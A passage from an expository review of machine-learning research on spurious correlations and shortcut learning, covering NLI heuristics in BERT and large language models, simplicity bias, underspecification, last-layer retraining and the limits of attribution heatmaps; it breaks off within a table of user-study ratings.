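McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models' behaviour was consistent with the three heuristics. DA ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer visited the doctors" from the first sentence paired with itself. It must therefore label both pairs "entailment" or neither.

For the other models, different rules could produce the same answers. A model might answer "entailment" whenever two sentences concern the same people and actions, even if they use different words. Or it might answer "entailment" for any pair of short, simple sentences of a kind that is rare in MNLI. HANS alone cannot rule these out because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in all 30,000 pairs, which leaves no pairs with little overlap for comparison. BERT's partial success on conjunctions also shows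 that it did not apply the overlap rule strictly.

A better test would change the overlap but keep the correct label the same, as Pfungst changed one condition at a time with the horse. Naik and colleagues came close to this in 2018 by adding "and true is true" to the hypotheses of MNLI pairs, which reduces the share of words in common without changing the correct label. McCoy and colleagues cite the results as further evidence that NLI models use lexical overlap. The added phrase shows that overlap affects the models' predictions, and HANS shows how badly the models fail when overlap suggests the wrong label.

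### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The failures might have come from the models' designs or from the lack of counterexamples in MNLI. To find out, the researchers added 30,000 new pairs to the training set, about 8% of its size, using the same thirty templates as HANS but none of its pairs. ESIM and BERT then scored 100%, to the nearest percent, on nearly every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90% on every part. DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, as expected, because it ignores word order. BERT's and ESIM's MNLI scores rose by 0.3 points each, while SPINN's fell by about 3 and DA's by about 6.

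BERT was therefore able to learn the distinctions, but it might have learned thirty templates without learning anything general about word order. To check this, McCoy and colleagues left six templates at a time out of the added data and tested the models on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Template left out | Correct label | Trained on MNLI only | Trained with the other templates added |
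|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" → "The judges saw the athlete" | Entailment | 98% | 20% |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" | Non-entailment | 22% | 98% |
| Clause after a verb such as "remembered" | Entailment | 99% | 43% |
| Adverb such as "probably" | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Adverb such as "certainly" | Entailment | 100% | 96% |
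| Passive premise, roles reversed | Non-entailment | 0% | 0% |
| Passive premise, roles kept | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

BERT's clearest success was on the adverbs. It did well on both kinds without having seen either in the added data, so it had learned something that carried over. The results on the swapped pairs are less convincing because BERT's accuracy on the athlete and the judges fell from 98% to 20% in the same experiment. It may have become more likely to answer "non-entailment" when the words changed order. The same shift could explain part of the improvement after "said", since accuracy after "remembered" fell by more than half.

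BERT mislabelled whichever kind of passive was missing from the added training data. When the data contained only passives with the roles reversed, it labelled every withheld passive "non-entailment", including those it had got right before. When the data contained only passives with the roles kept, it labelled the role-reversed ones "entailment". McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the first case BERT had replaced one spurious feature with another, learning to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

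The researchers also tested BERT on another team's sentence pairs, which made comparisons such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. Training with the full set of added examples raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%. Accuracy on long ones rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

### Differences between training runs

The original BERT scores came from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, their scores ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%.

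The 0% on swapped subjects and objects turned out to be the lowest score among runs that averaged 19% and reached as high as 66%. So BERT trained on MNLI can sometimes tell who did what to whom, though most runs did badly. Other failures were much more consistent across runs. No run scored above 4% on non-entailed passives, or above 14% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs as a whole.

Choosing the run with the best MNLI score would not reliably find a good one, because the MNLI scores barely differ. All 100 models were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI pairs and wrong on the same 526. One of those 526 has a premise in which Ca'daan leaves Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and a hypothesis that swaps the two animals. The overlap problem therefore also occurs in sentences that nobody wrote to test for it, but too rarely to affect the score. *Understanding the Inner Workings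 of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work which found that the runs that did well on overlap pairs and those that did badly had ended up in separate regions of parameter values.

Researchers still use HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reported that BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Training methods meant to remove the heuristics raised the score on those pairs to between 40% and 54%, with large differences between runs. These results are for a small model from 2018. A high score from a current language model would be hard to interpret, because HANS and the code that generates it have been public since 2019 and may be in the model's training data.

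### Language models and statements they already accept

Large language models can do NLI without training on an NLI dataset, so the habits of SNLI's and MNLI's writers need not affect them. They can still answer from the hypothesis alone if it appeared in their training data. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They gave each model four worked examples, then sentence pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset, where both sentences in a pair name the same people or things but use different predicates.

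They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered "true". They then replaced the predicate in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but the replacement "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. With these random premises, the models should almost never have answered "entailment". LLaMA did so 1.9 times as often when the hypothesis was attested as when it was not, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM 2.0 times. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did imply the hypothesis, so some of these answers were correct, but that alone would not explain the difference.

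In another experiment, the researchers changed only the names. For example, they replaced India and rice in "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice" with another place and food. The inference stays valid, but the new statement is unlikely to have been in the model's training data. When the new names were frequently mentioned ones, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 correctly identified fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. PaLM's share fell from 76.2% to 52.4% and LLaMA's from 68.4% to 53.7%. These drops are stronger evidence of what the answers depend on than the HANS scores are, because the edit leaves the intended feature intact.

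McKenna and colleagues then separated the pairs in which attestation predicts the right label from those in which it predicts the wrong one. "Google bought YouTube" implies "Google owns YouTube", which the models label true, so attestation gives the right answer. It gives the wrong answer when the sentences are reversed, because the models also label "Google bought YouTube" true, but owning a company doesn't imply having bought it. The score in the table is 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect classifier. RTE-1 is an older and more varied NLI test.

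| Model | Levy/Holt, attestation right | Levy/Holt, attestation wrong | RTE-1, attestation right | RTE-1, attestation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, two of the three models did little better than chance when attestation suggested the wrong label. PaLM's performance fell only slightly on RTE-1, which shows that the effect depends heavily on the test. The researchers could not inspect the training data, so they count a statement as "attested" if the model labels it true, and infer that its training data included something to that effect. Some of the models' success remained after the researchers controlled for the biases they studied, and they acknowledge that this might reflect a real ability to draw inferences.

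*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias with the earlier hypothesis-only results. In both cases, the model can answer without the premise, but the cue in SNLI came from the people who wrote the dataset, while attestation bias comes from the language model's pretraining text. A more carefully written NLI dataset would therefore not remove this bias.

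### Word frequency and more recent models

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, towards answering "entailment" when the predicate in the hypothesis is more common than the one in the premise. A word's frequency does not determine what follows from it, but this bias often gives the right answer because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. For example, whispering implies talking, and "talk" is more common than "whisper".

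In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) tested newer models for this bias before and after fine-tuning them on an NLI dataset. The scores below measure how well a model ranks entailed pairs above non-entailed ones.

| Model | Frequency right, before | Frequency wrong, before | Frequency right, after | Frequency wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
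| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |

Fine-tuning helped the three smaller models considerably, but almost entirely on pairs where frequency suggests the right label. On the other pairs, no model gained as much as two points, and two got slightly worse. The improvement on an ordinary test would therefore mostly reflect better use of the frequency cue. However, the two sets contain different pairs, and those in which a rare word follows from a common one may be inherently harder. That could explain some of the gap between the sets before fine-tuning, but not why the gap widened in all four models.

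*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models still did better on inferences involving metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. Longer sentences were also associated with worse results, and the study did not vary overlap separately, so it does not show how much overlap itself contributed.

The most recent evidence comes from a related task, answering questions about cause and effect. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLADDER, a program that generates such questions. A question might give the chance of recovery with and without a drug, describe what else influences recovery, and ask whether the drug helps. In principle, the answer depends on those other influences. But when the researchers removed the description of them, along with other background, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to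 4.2 percentage points.

Like the hypothesis-only tests, this shows that the questions can be answered without information they are supposed to require. For some types of question, comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer almost every time. Models might use that comparison only when the description is missing and reason properly when it is there, but Clarke and colleagues also found that models with high scores on CLADDER did no better than chance on CounterBench, a test with similar design and wording. A general ability to reason about causes should have carried over.

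## Why does training settle on a spurious feature?

The loss depends only on a model's outputs and the labels, so two rules that give the same outputs on the training data have the same loss. If every horse picture has a tag and no other picture does, a rule based on the tag can have the same loss as one based on the animal's shape. Which rule the model learns must then depend on something else, such as the scale of the inputs, the design of the model or the random numbers it starts from.

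In some datasets, the rule with the lowest loss is the spurious one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous, and they may have used information that the photographs don't show. The most accurate classifier for those photographs would therefore use the ink, even though a new patient's skin would have none before a diagnosis. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for a simpler kind of model, where relying on a spurious correlation can improve predictions on data from the same source as the training data.

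### A worked example

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Let the label y be +1 for "horse" and −1 for "other". The intended feature x₁ always equals y, and the spurious feature x₂ always equals 3y. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Multiplying it by y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct and here is the same for every training example:

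m = w₁ + 3w₂.

The probability of the correct class is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin w₁ + 3w₂, and the loss is −log p. The loss therefore depends on the weights only through this sum. The weights (4, 0), which use only the intended feature, and (0, 4/3), which use only the spurious one, both give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018.

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls as that weight increases. This rate is 1 − p for w₁ and 3(1 − p) for w₂, because x₂ is three times as large as x₁, so each step adds three times as much to w₂ as to w₁. If both start at zero, w₂ is always three times w₁. The table uses a step size of 0.1.

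| | w₁ | w₂ | Intended contribution to margin | Spurious contribution to margin | Probability of correct class | The same, with x₂ flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one step | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| After two steps | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| At a margin of 4 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

The spurious feature contributes nine times as much to the margin as the other feature because both its value and its weight are three times as large. If the spurious feature changes sign, the margin becomes w₁ − 9w₁ = −8w₁, so the model gives the wrong answer, and more training only makes it more confident in that answer.

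The spurious feature dominates here only because its values are larger. If the intended feature were the one with values of ±3, it would dominate instead. Gradient descent has also found the smallest weights that give a margin of 4, as measured by the sum w₁² + w₂². This sum is 1.6 for its solution and 16 for the weights (4, 0).

A model can learn the spurious feature faster at first even if that feature doesn't always agree with the label. If it agrees in a fraction α of examples, the first training step changes its weight, w₂, by 3(2α − 1) times as much as the intended feature's weight, w₁. When α = 0.95, that is 2.7 times as much. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for a simple network. The network learns the spurious feature faster at the start if βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where βₛ and β_c are the strengths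 of the spurious and intended features.

### Simple features and hard ones

A neural network computes its own features from the input, so they have no fixed scale like the 1 and the 3 above. How hard a feature is to compute seems to have a similar effect. Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency of training to produce models that rely on simple features.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between classes. For their simplest feature, one class has high values and the other low values, so the boundary needs only one piece. For a harder feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four. The researchers built a dataset with one simple feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly.

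Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 five-band features, then scrambled some of the features by giving each example values taken from other examples. Scrambling the simple feature left the networks no better than chance at ranking one class above the other. Scrambling all 49 others at once left the ranking perfect. The networks could learn the five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was missing.

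Shah and colleagues found the same with pictures that had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle pictures without the digits. Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every seven-band feature was always right. The networks still used the simple one, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%.

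These datasets are artificial, with a much sharper contrast between easy and hard features than most real data would have. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that earlier studies used such data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features tend to be the simple ones. A copyright tag that always sits in the same corner fits this hypothesis well, but a bias towards simple features would help when the intended feature is the simpler one.

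Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network's preference among features is partly predictable before training. They generated images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and passed them through an untrained network. They then trained a decoder, a linear classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activity. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these properties both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Training sometimes made the less favoured property harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network.

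One experiment tested whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that was more reliable. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature that a weighted sum could compute, and the second half contained a hard feature that it could not. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed only 80% of the time. The network had only 256 training examples, but these were enough to learn the hard feature, since the network relied on it when the easy feature was uninformative.

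### Differences that come from chance

Ease of learning only partly determines which features a model relies on. In McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs of BERT, scores were nearly identical on MNLI but varied widely on HANS. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They tested for this by repeating the procedure with different random seeds, then comparing the resulting models on stress tests, which examine behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

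Researchers trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. The models averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the pixelated pictures.

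Another of their tests measured reliance on a spurious feature, gender. They trained BERT from scratch on general text five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession on a list, they compared how similar the model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to the same sentence about a woman and about a man. They then correlated the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, and it was only weakly related to accuracy on the task. Strong reliance on gender was therefore not necessary for a good score, unlike reliance on the surgical ink.

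In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks consistently relied on the simple feature, probably because the features differed so much in difficulty that the networks' random starting weights hardly mattered. Consistent with this, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks that used an easy feature ended up more alike from run to run than networks that had to use a hard one.

### Memorising the counterexamples

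Most real training sets contain some counterexamples, such as horses without a tag. In the worked example, a few would be enough to correct the model eventually. If the spurious feature points the wrong way in 5% of the examples, the model at first gets those examples wrong, and its loss on them rises until they dominate the gradient. With enough training, w₂ levels off near 0.49 while w₁ keeps growing. Once w₁ passes 3 × 0.49, or about 1.47, the model gets every example right.

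That model has only two weights and no other way to fit the exceptions. A large network can instead memorise them, using details that occur in only one training picture, and keep using the spurious feature for everything else. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found this even in a linear model, where the spurious feature was scaled up and the intended feature was always right. The training loss fell to around a billionth, so the model had fitted the exceptions almost perfectly, but it still relied on the spurious feature and got most new exceptions wrong.

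In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested how a model's size affects its reliance on spurious features. In one task, models had to tell blond from non-blond people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which very few men are blond. The researchers weighted the loss so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The smallest network misclassified some training pictures, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its test accuracy on the group it classified least well, was 74.4%. The largest networks classified every training picture correctly and had better average test accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%.

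To explain the result, the researchers generated 3,000 examples in which the spurious feature disagreed with the label 10% of the time. A model that follows the spurious feature has to memorise those 300 exceptions. The intended feature was so noisy that even the best rule based on it alone would get about 16% of the examples (476) wrong, so a model that follows it has more to memorise. As expected, large models did badly on new exceptions, and the problem disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

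They then proved a version of this for linear models. Each training example has its own pattern of noise, and a model memorises an example by giving weight to its pattern, which makes the weights larger overall. Gradient descent approaches the direction of the smallest weights that fit the data, as it did in the worked example. Let ‖w‖² be the sum of the squared weights, n the number of examples and n_min the number of counterexamples. With positive constants a, b and c that do not depend on these numbers,

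‖w‖² ≤ a + b · n_min for some model that uses only the spurious feature, and

‖w‖² ≥ c · n for every model that uses only the intended one.

When counterexamples are rare enough, the first quantity is smaller and training settles on the spurious rule. The full proof covers only an extreme case, with at most about one counterexample in 2,000.

If this explanation is right, removing ordinary examples should also help, because a model that uses the noisy intended feature then has fewer errors to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues discarded pictures from CelebA at random until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Giving the rare pictures more weight had not achieved this. In the linear case, this is because the weighting no longer affects which solution gradient descent approaches once the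 model can fit every example.

Model size is only part of the cause. Without the weighting, small models also did badly on the rare groups, presumably because those groups contributed so little to the loss.

### Is the intended feature missing or only unused?

A network that relies on the background may have learned nothing useful about the birds, or it may have learned to recognise them but give that information too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) investigated this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water, varying how often the background matched the bird. They then tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey.

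| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds well once the misleading background was removed. Its earlier training on ImageNet may explain much of this ability.

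The researchers therefore trained networks from scratch on pairs of images like the digits and vehicles, with the digit as the spurious feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, they could decode the intended feature from the network almost as well as from one trained without the digit. When the digit always matched the label, decoding still worked for pairs of digits and for digits with clothes, but failed for digits with cars and trucks, where the difference in difficulty was greatest.

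Based on these findings, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a correction that takes little compute, called deep feature reweighting. The last layer of a network is a logistic regression on the features from the earlier layers. They trained a network normally, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. In that dataset, the spurious feature does not predict the label.

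| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Mentions of groups, such as a religion | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

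The large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA show that the earlier layers already contained most of the necessary information. The gain on MNLI was much smaller. Average accuracy fell in all four cases, as expected when the test data still contain the correlation that the new layer no longer uses. The method also needs group labels for the small set.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to compare training methods. Ordinary training produced features about as useful as those from methods designed to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. The network's design and earlier training made a large difference, so a good result with one network may not carry over to another.

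Retraining the last layer can work only if the network has learned the intended feature, as *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) points out. Training doesn't guarantee this. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with zeros and ones, no decoder could reliably recover the hard feature when the network wasn't using it. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer network that quickly learns the spurious feature, while its response to the intended one hardly changes from its random starting value.

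A model may also learn the intended feature in a form that is hard to separate from the spurious one. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that a single input to the last layer often mixes the two. A new last layer must then either keep both features or lose some of each.

ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer partly corrects this. On pictures where texture and shape conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

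## How can one tell which features a model relies on?

A decoder can show that a network has computed a feature, but the network's output may not depend on that feature. For evidence of whether it does, researchers test the model on data where the spurious feature no longer accompanies the label, compute attributions (scores for how much each part of the input contributed), or change one feature and check whether the output changes. With language models, they can also read the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

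| Evidence | What a clear result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test without the usual correlation | The model does worse once the correlation breaks | Which feature was responsible, if the test data differ in other ways too |
| Attribution | Which parts of an input affect the score, according to one formula | Whether those parts are linked to the label |
| Changing one feature | The output depends on what the researcher changed | Whether the edit also changed something else |
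| Written reasoning | The model mentions a feature | Whether the answer depended on it, or on something the text omits |

### Breaking the correlation

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats, using 9,600 photographs. They made three versions of the collection. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermark. The table shows how well each network ranked dogs above cats, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

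| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally common | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The network trained with the watermark mostly on dogs scored 0.92, but only 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. The network trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on the same pictures, so the drop was not simply due to harder pictures. Removing the watermark from every picture lowered the score less, probably because the watermark could then no longer lead the network to rank a cat above a dog. In a second experiment, the researchers made many vehicle pictures lighter and many animal pictures darker. The score of a network trained on these fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class.

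These drops can be traced to the watermark and the brightness because the researchers changed nothing else. A low score on HANS is harder to interpret, because HANS also differs from MNLI in other ways. Even so, tests of this kind need no access to the model's internals, and they directly measure the failure most people worry about. But someone has to suspect the feature before they can build the test.

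### A large weight on an unrelated input

Attributions give a score to every part of the input, whether or not anyone suspects it, but a high score doesn't mean that the feature is linked to the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this with a very small example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

Suppose two sensors record brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest, s, along with noise, d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the noise:

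x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The model has to recover s. A weighted sum of the two inputs is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d,

so the noise disappears only if w₂ = −w₁. The perfect model therefore has the weights 1 and −1. The table works through four cases, with made-up values for the signal and the noise.

| Signal s | Noise d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
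| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The second input is 3 or −3 equally often whatever the signal's value, so it can't predict the signal on its own. Yet its weight is as large as the first input's. An input like this, which improves predictions without being predictive itself, is called a suppressor variable.

The suppressor's weight can also be the larger of the two. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives the example with general coefficients, which imply that if the second sensor picks up the noise at half strength, its weight must be −2. Haufe and colleagues give another case, in which the two inputs share only part of their noise. The first input alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second 0.04. The best combination reaches 0.92 and gives the second input twice the weight of the first.

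The common attribution methods also give credit to suppressors. In the first row of the table, the input gradients are 1 and −1. LRP, which produced the horse heatmaps, divides the score of 1 into 4 for the first input and −3 for the second. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists about a dozen methods that do this, including several of the most widely used.

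Researchers usually check an attribution by removing the highly rated inputs and seeing whether the model gets worse, but this doesn't detect this problem. Replacing x₂ with zero changes the model's outputs in the four cases to 4, −2, 2 and −4. Two of these have the wrong sign, so the high score for x₂ would pass the check.

Attributing importance to x₂ is correct in one sense, because changing x₂ while holding x₁ fixed changes the output. Defenders of attribution methods can say that these methods are meant to identify the inputs a model uses, and that they did so here. Haufe and colleagues grant that most methods have this aim, but they object to concluding from a high score on an irrelevant-looking input that the model has learned a spurious correlation. In their example, a hiring model puts a large weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance,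 or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from some other input. In the second case, deleting the attribute could make the model's decisions depend more on sex.

The result of an intervention also depends on where one intervenes. Changing x₂ alone changes the output, so the model depends on the sensor. Changing the noise at its source, say from 3 to −3, changes both inputs together and leaves the output the same, so the model does not depend on the heartbeat.

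For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed comparing each input separately with the model's output. In the example, the output is s, which is unrelated to the suppressor x₂, so x₂'s score drops to zero. But an input can correlate with the output even if the model doesn't use it. If a classifier uses only the tag on horse pictures, its output also correlates with the horse's outline, because tags and horses occur together. The outline would therefore receive a nonzero score, although the classifier ignores it.

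### Do heatmaps follow the model or the picture?

Clark and colleagues also used their watermarked pictures to test attribution methods. If a heatmap shows what a model has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in heatmaps for the network that learned to associate it with dogs than in heatmaps for the networks whose training pictures didn't link the two.

They applied five methods, including two versions of LRP, one with the settings from the horse study. For each heatmap, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 when the picture had a watermark and around 1 when it did not. Whether the picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had indicated the class in training or had been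 equally common on both animals explained 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for the networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly highlight whatever stands out in the picture. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar-looking maps. In another experiment, they stored the pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks performed as well as before, but some of the methods now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it. This can happen with the basic LRP formula because it multiplies each input by its weight, so a pixel stored as zero gets no relevance, however much changing it would affect the model's output.

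The study makes it hard to treat a highlighted watermark as evidence of a spurious correlation, but the heatmaps may still have correctly shown what affected the output. The networks that had never seen a watermark did worse when one appeared mostly on dogs (0.85 instead of 0.90), so the watermark was affecting them. The networks trained with the watermark on half of each class may have been subtracting it from the animal underneath, as in the sensor example. The researchers also discarded the sign of each attribution, so the heatmaps couldn't show whether the watermark counted for or against "dog".

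The study tested one standard type of network and left the methods at their default settings, partly to match the earlier horse study. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more attribution when it had indicated the class, but the difference was too small to be useful for a single picture.

The horse pictures are better evidence that heatmaps don't merely highlight whatever stands out, because the tag appeared in the heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier but not in those for the neural network. The comparison is imperfect, since the researchers had to adapt LRP differently to the two designs, but the results of editing the pictures agreed with the heatmaps.

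### Can explanations reveal a feature that nobody suspected?

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a tag can test for that directly, so explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects a spurious feature. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they help in that case.

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class of the training pictures. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They called the model spurious if it then moved more than 85% of these pictures to the signal's class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every combination of signal and class.

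They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. By their own rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the tag on the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

| Heatmaps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
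| Spurious model on tagged pictures, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged pictures, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can point to a tag when the picture contains one. But the values in the second row are not much lower, so the methods also point to the tag when the model doesn't rely on it. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' later findings on watermarks. None of the methods reliably picked out the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

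The last row covers the case of a developer who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert the developer to the problem. The results support this well for guided backpropagation, which produced very similar heatmaps for the two models. The other three methods produced heatmaps that were only weakly similar. A developer would still struggle to learn anything from the differences, because a heatmap of an untagged picture can't highlight a tag, and two normal models might also produce different heatmaps.

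In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps, TCAV scores how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions list the training examples that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

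| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
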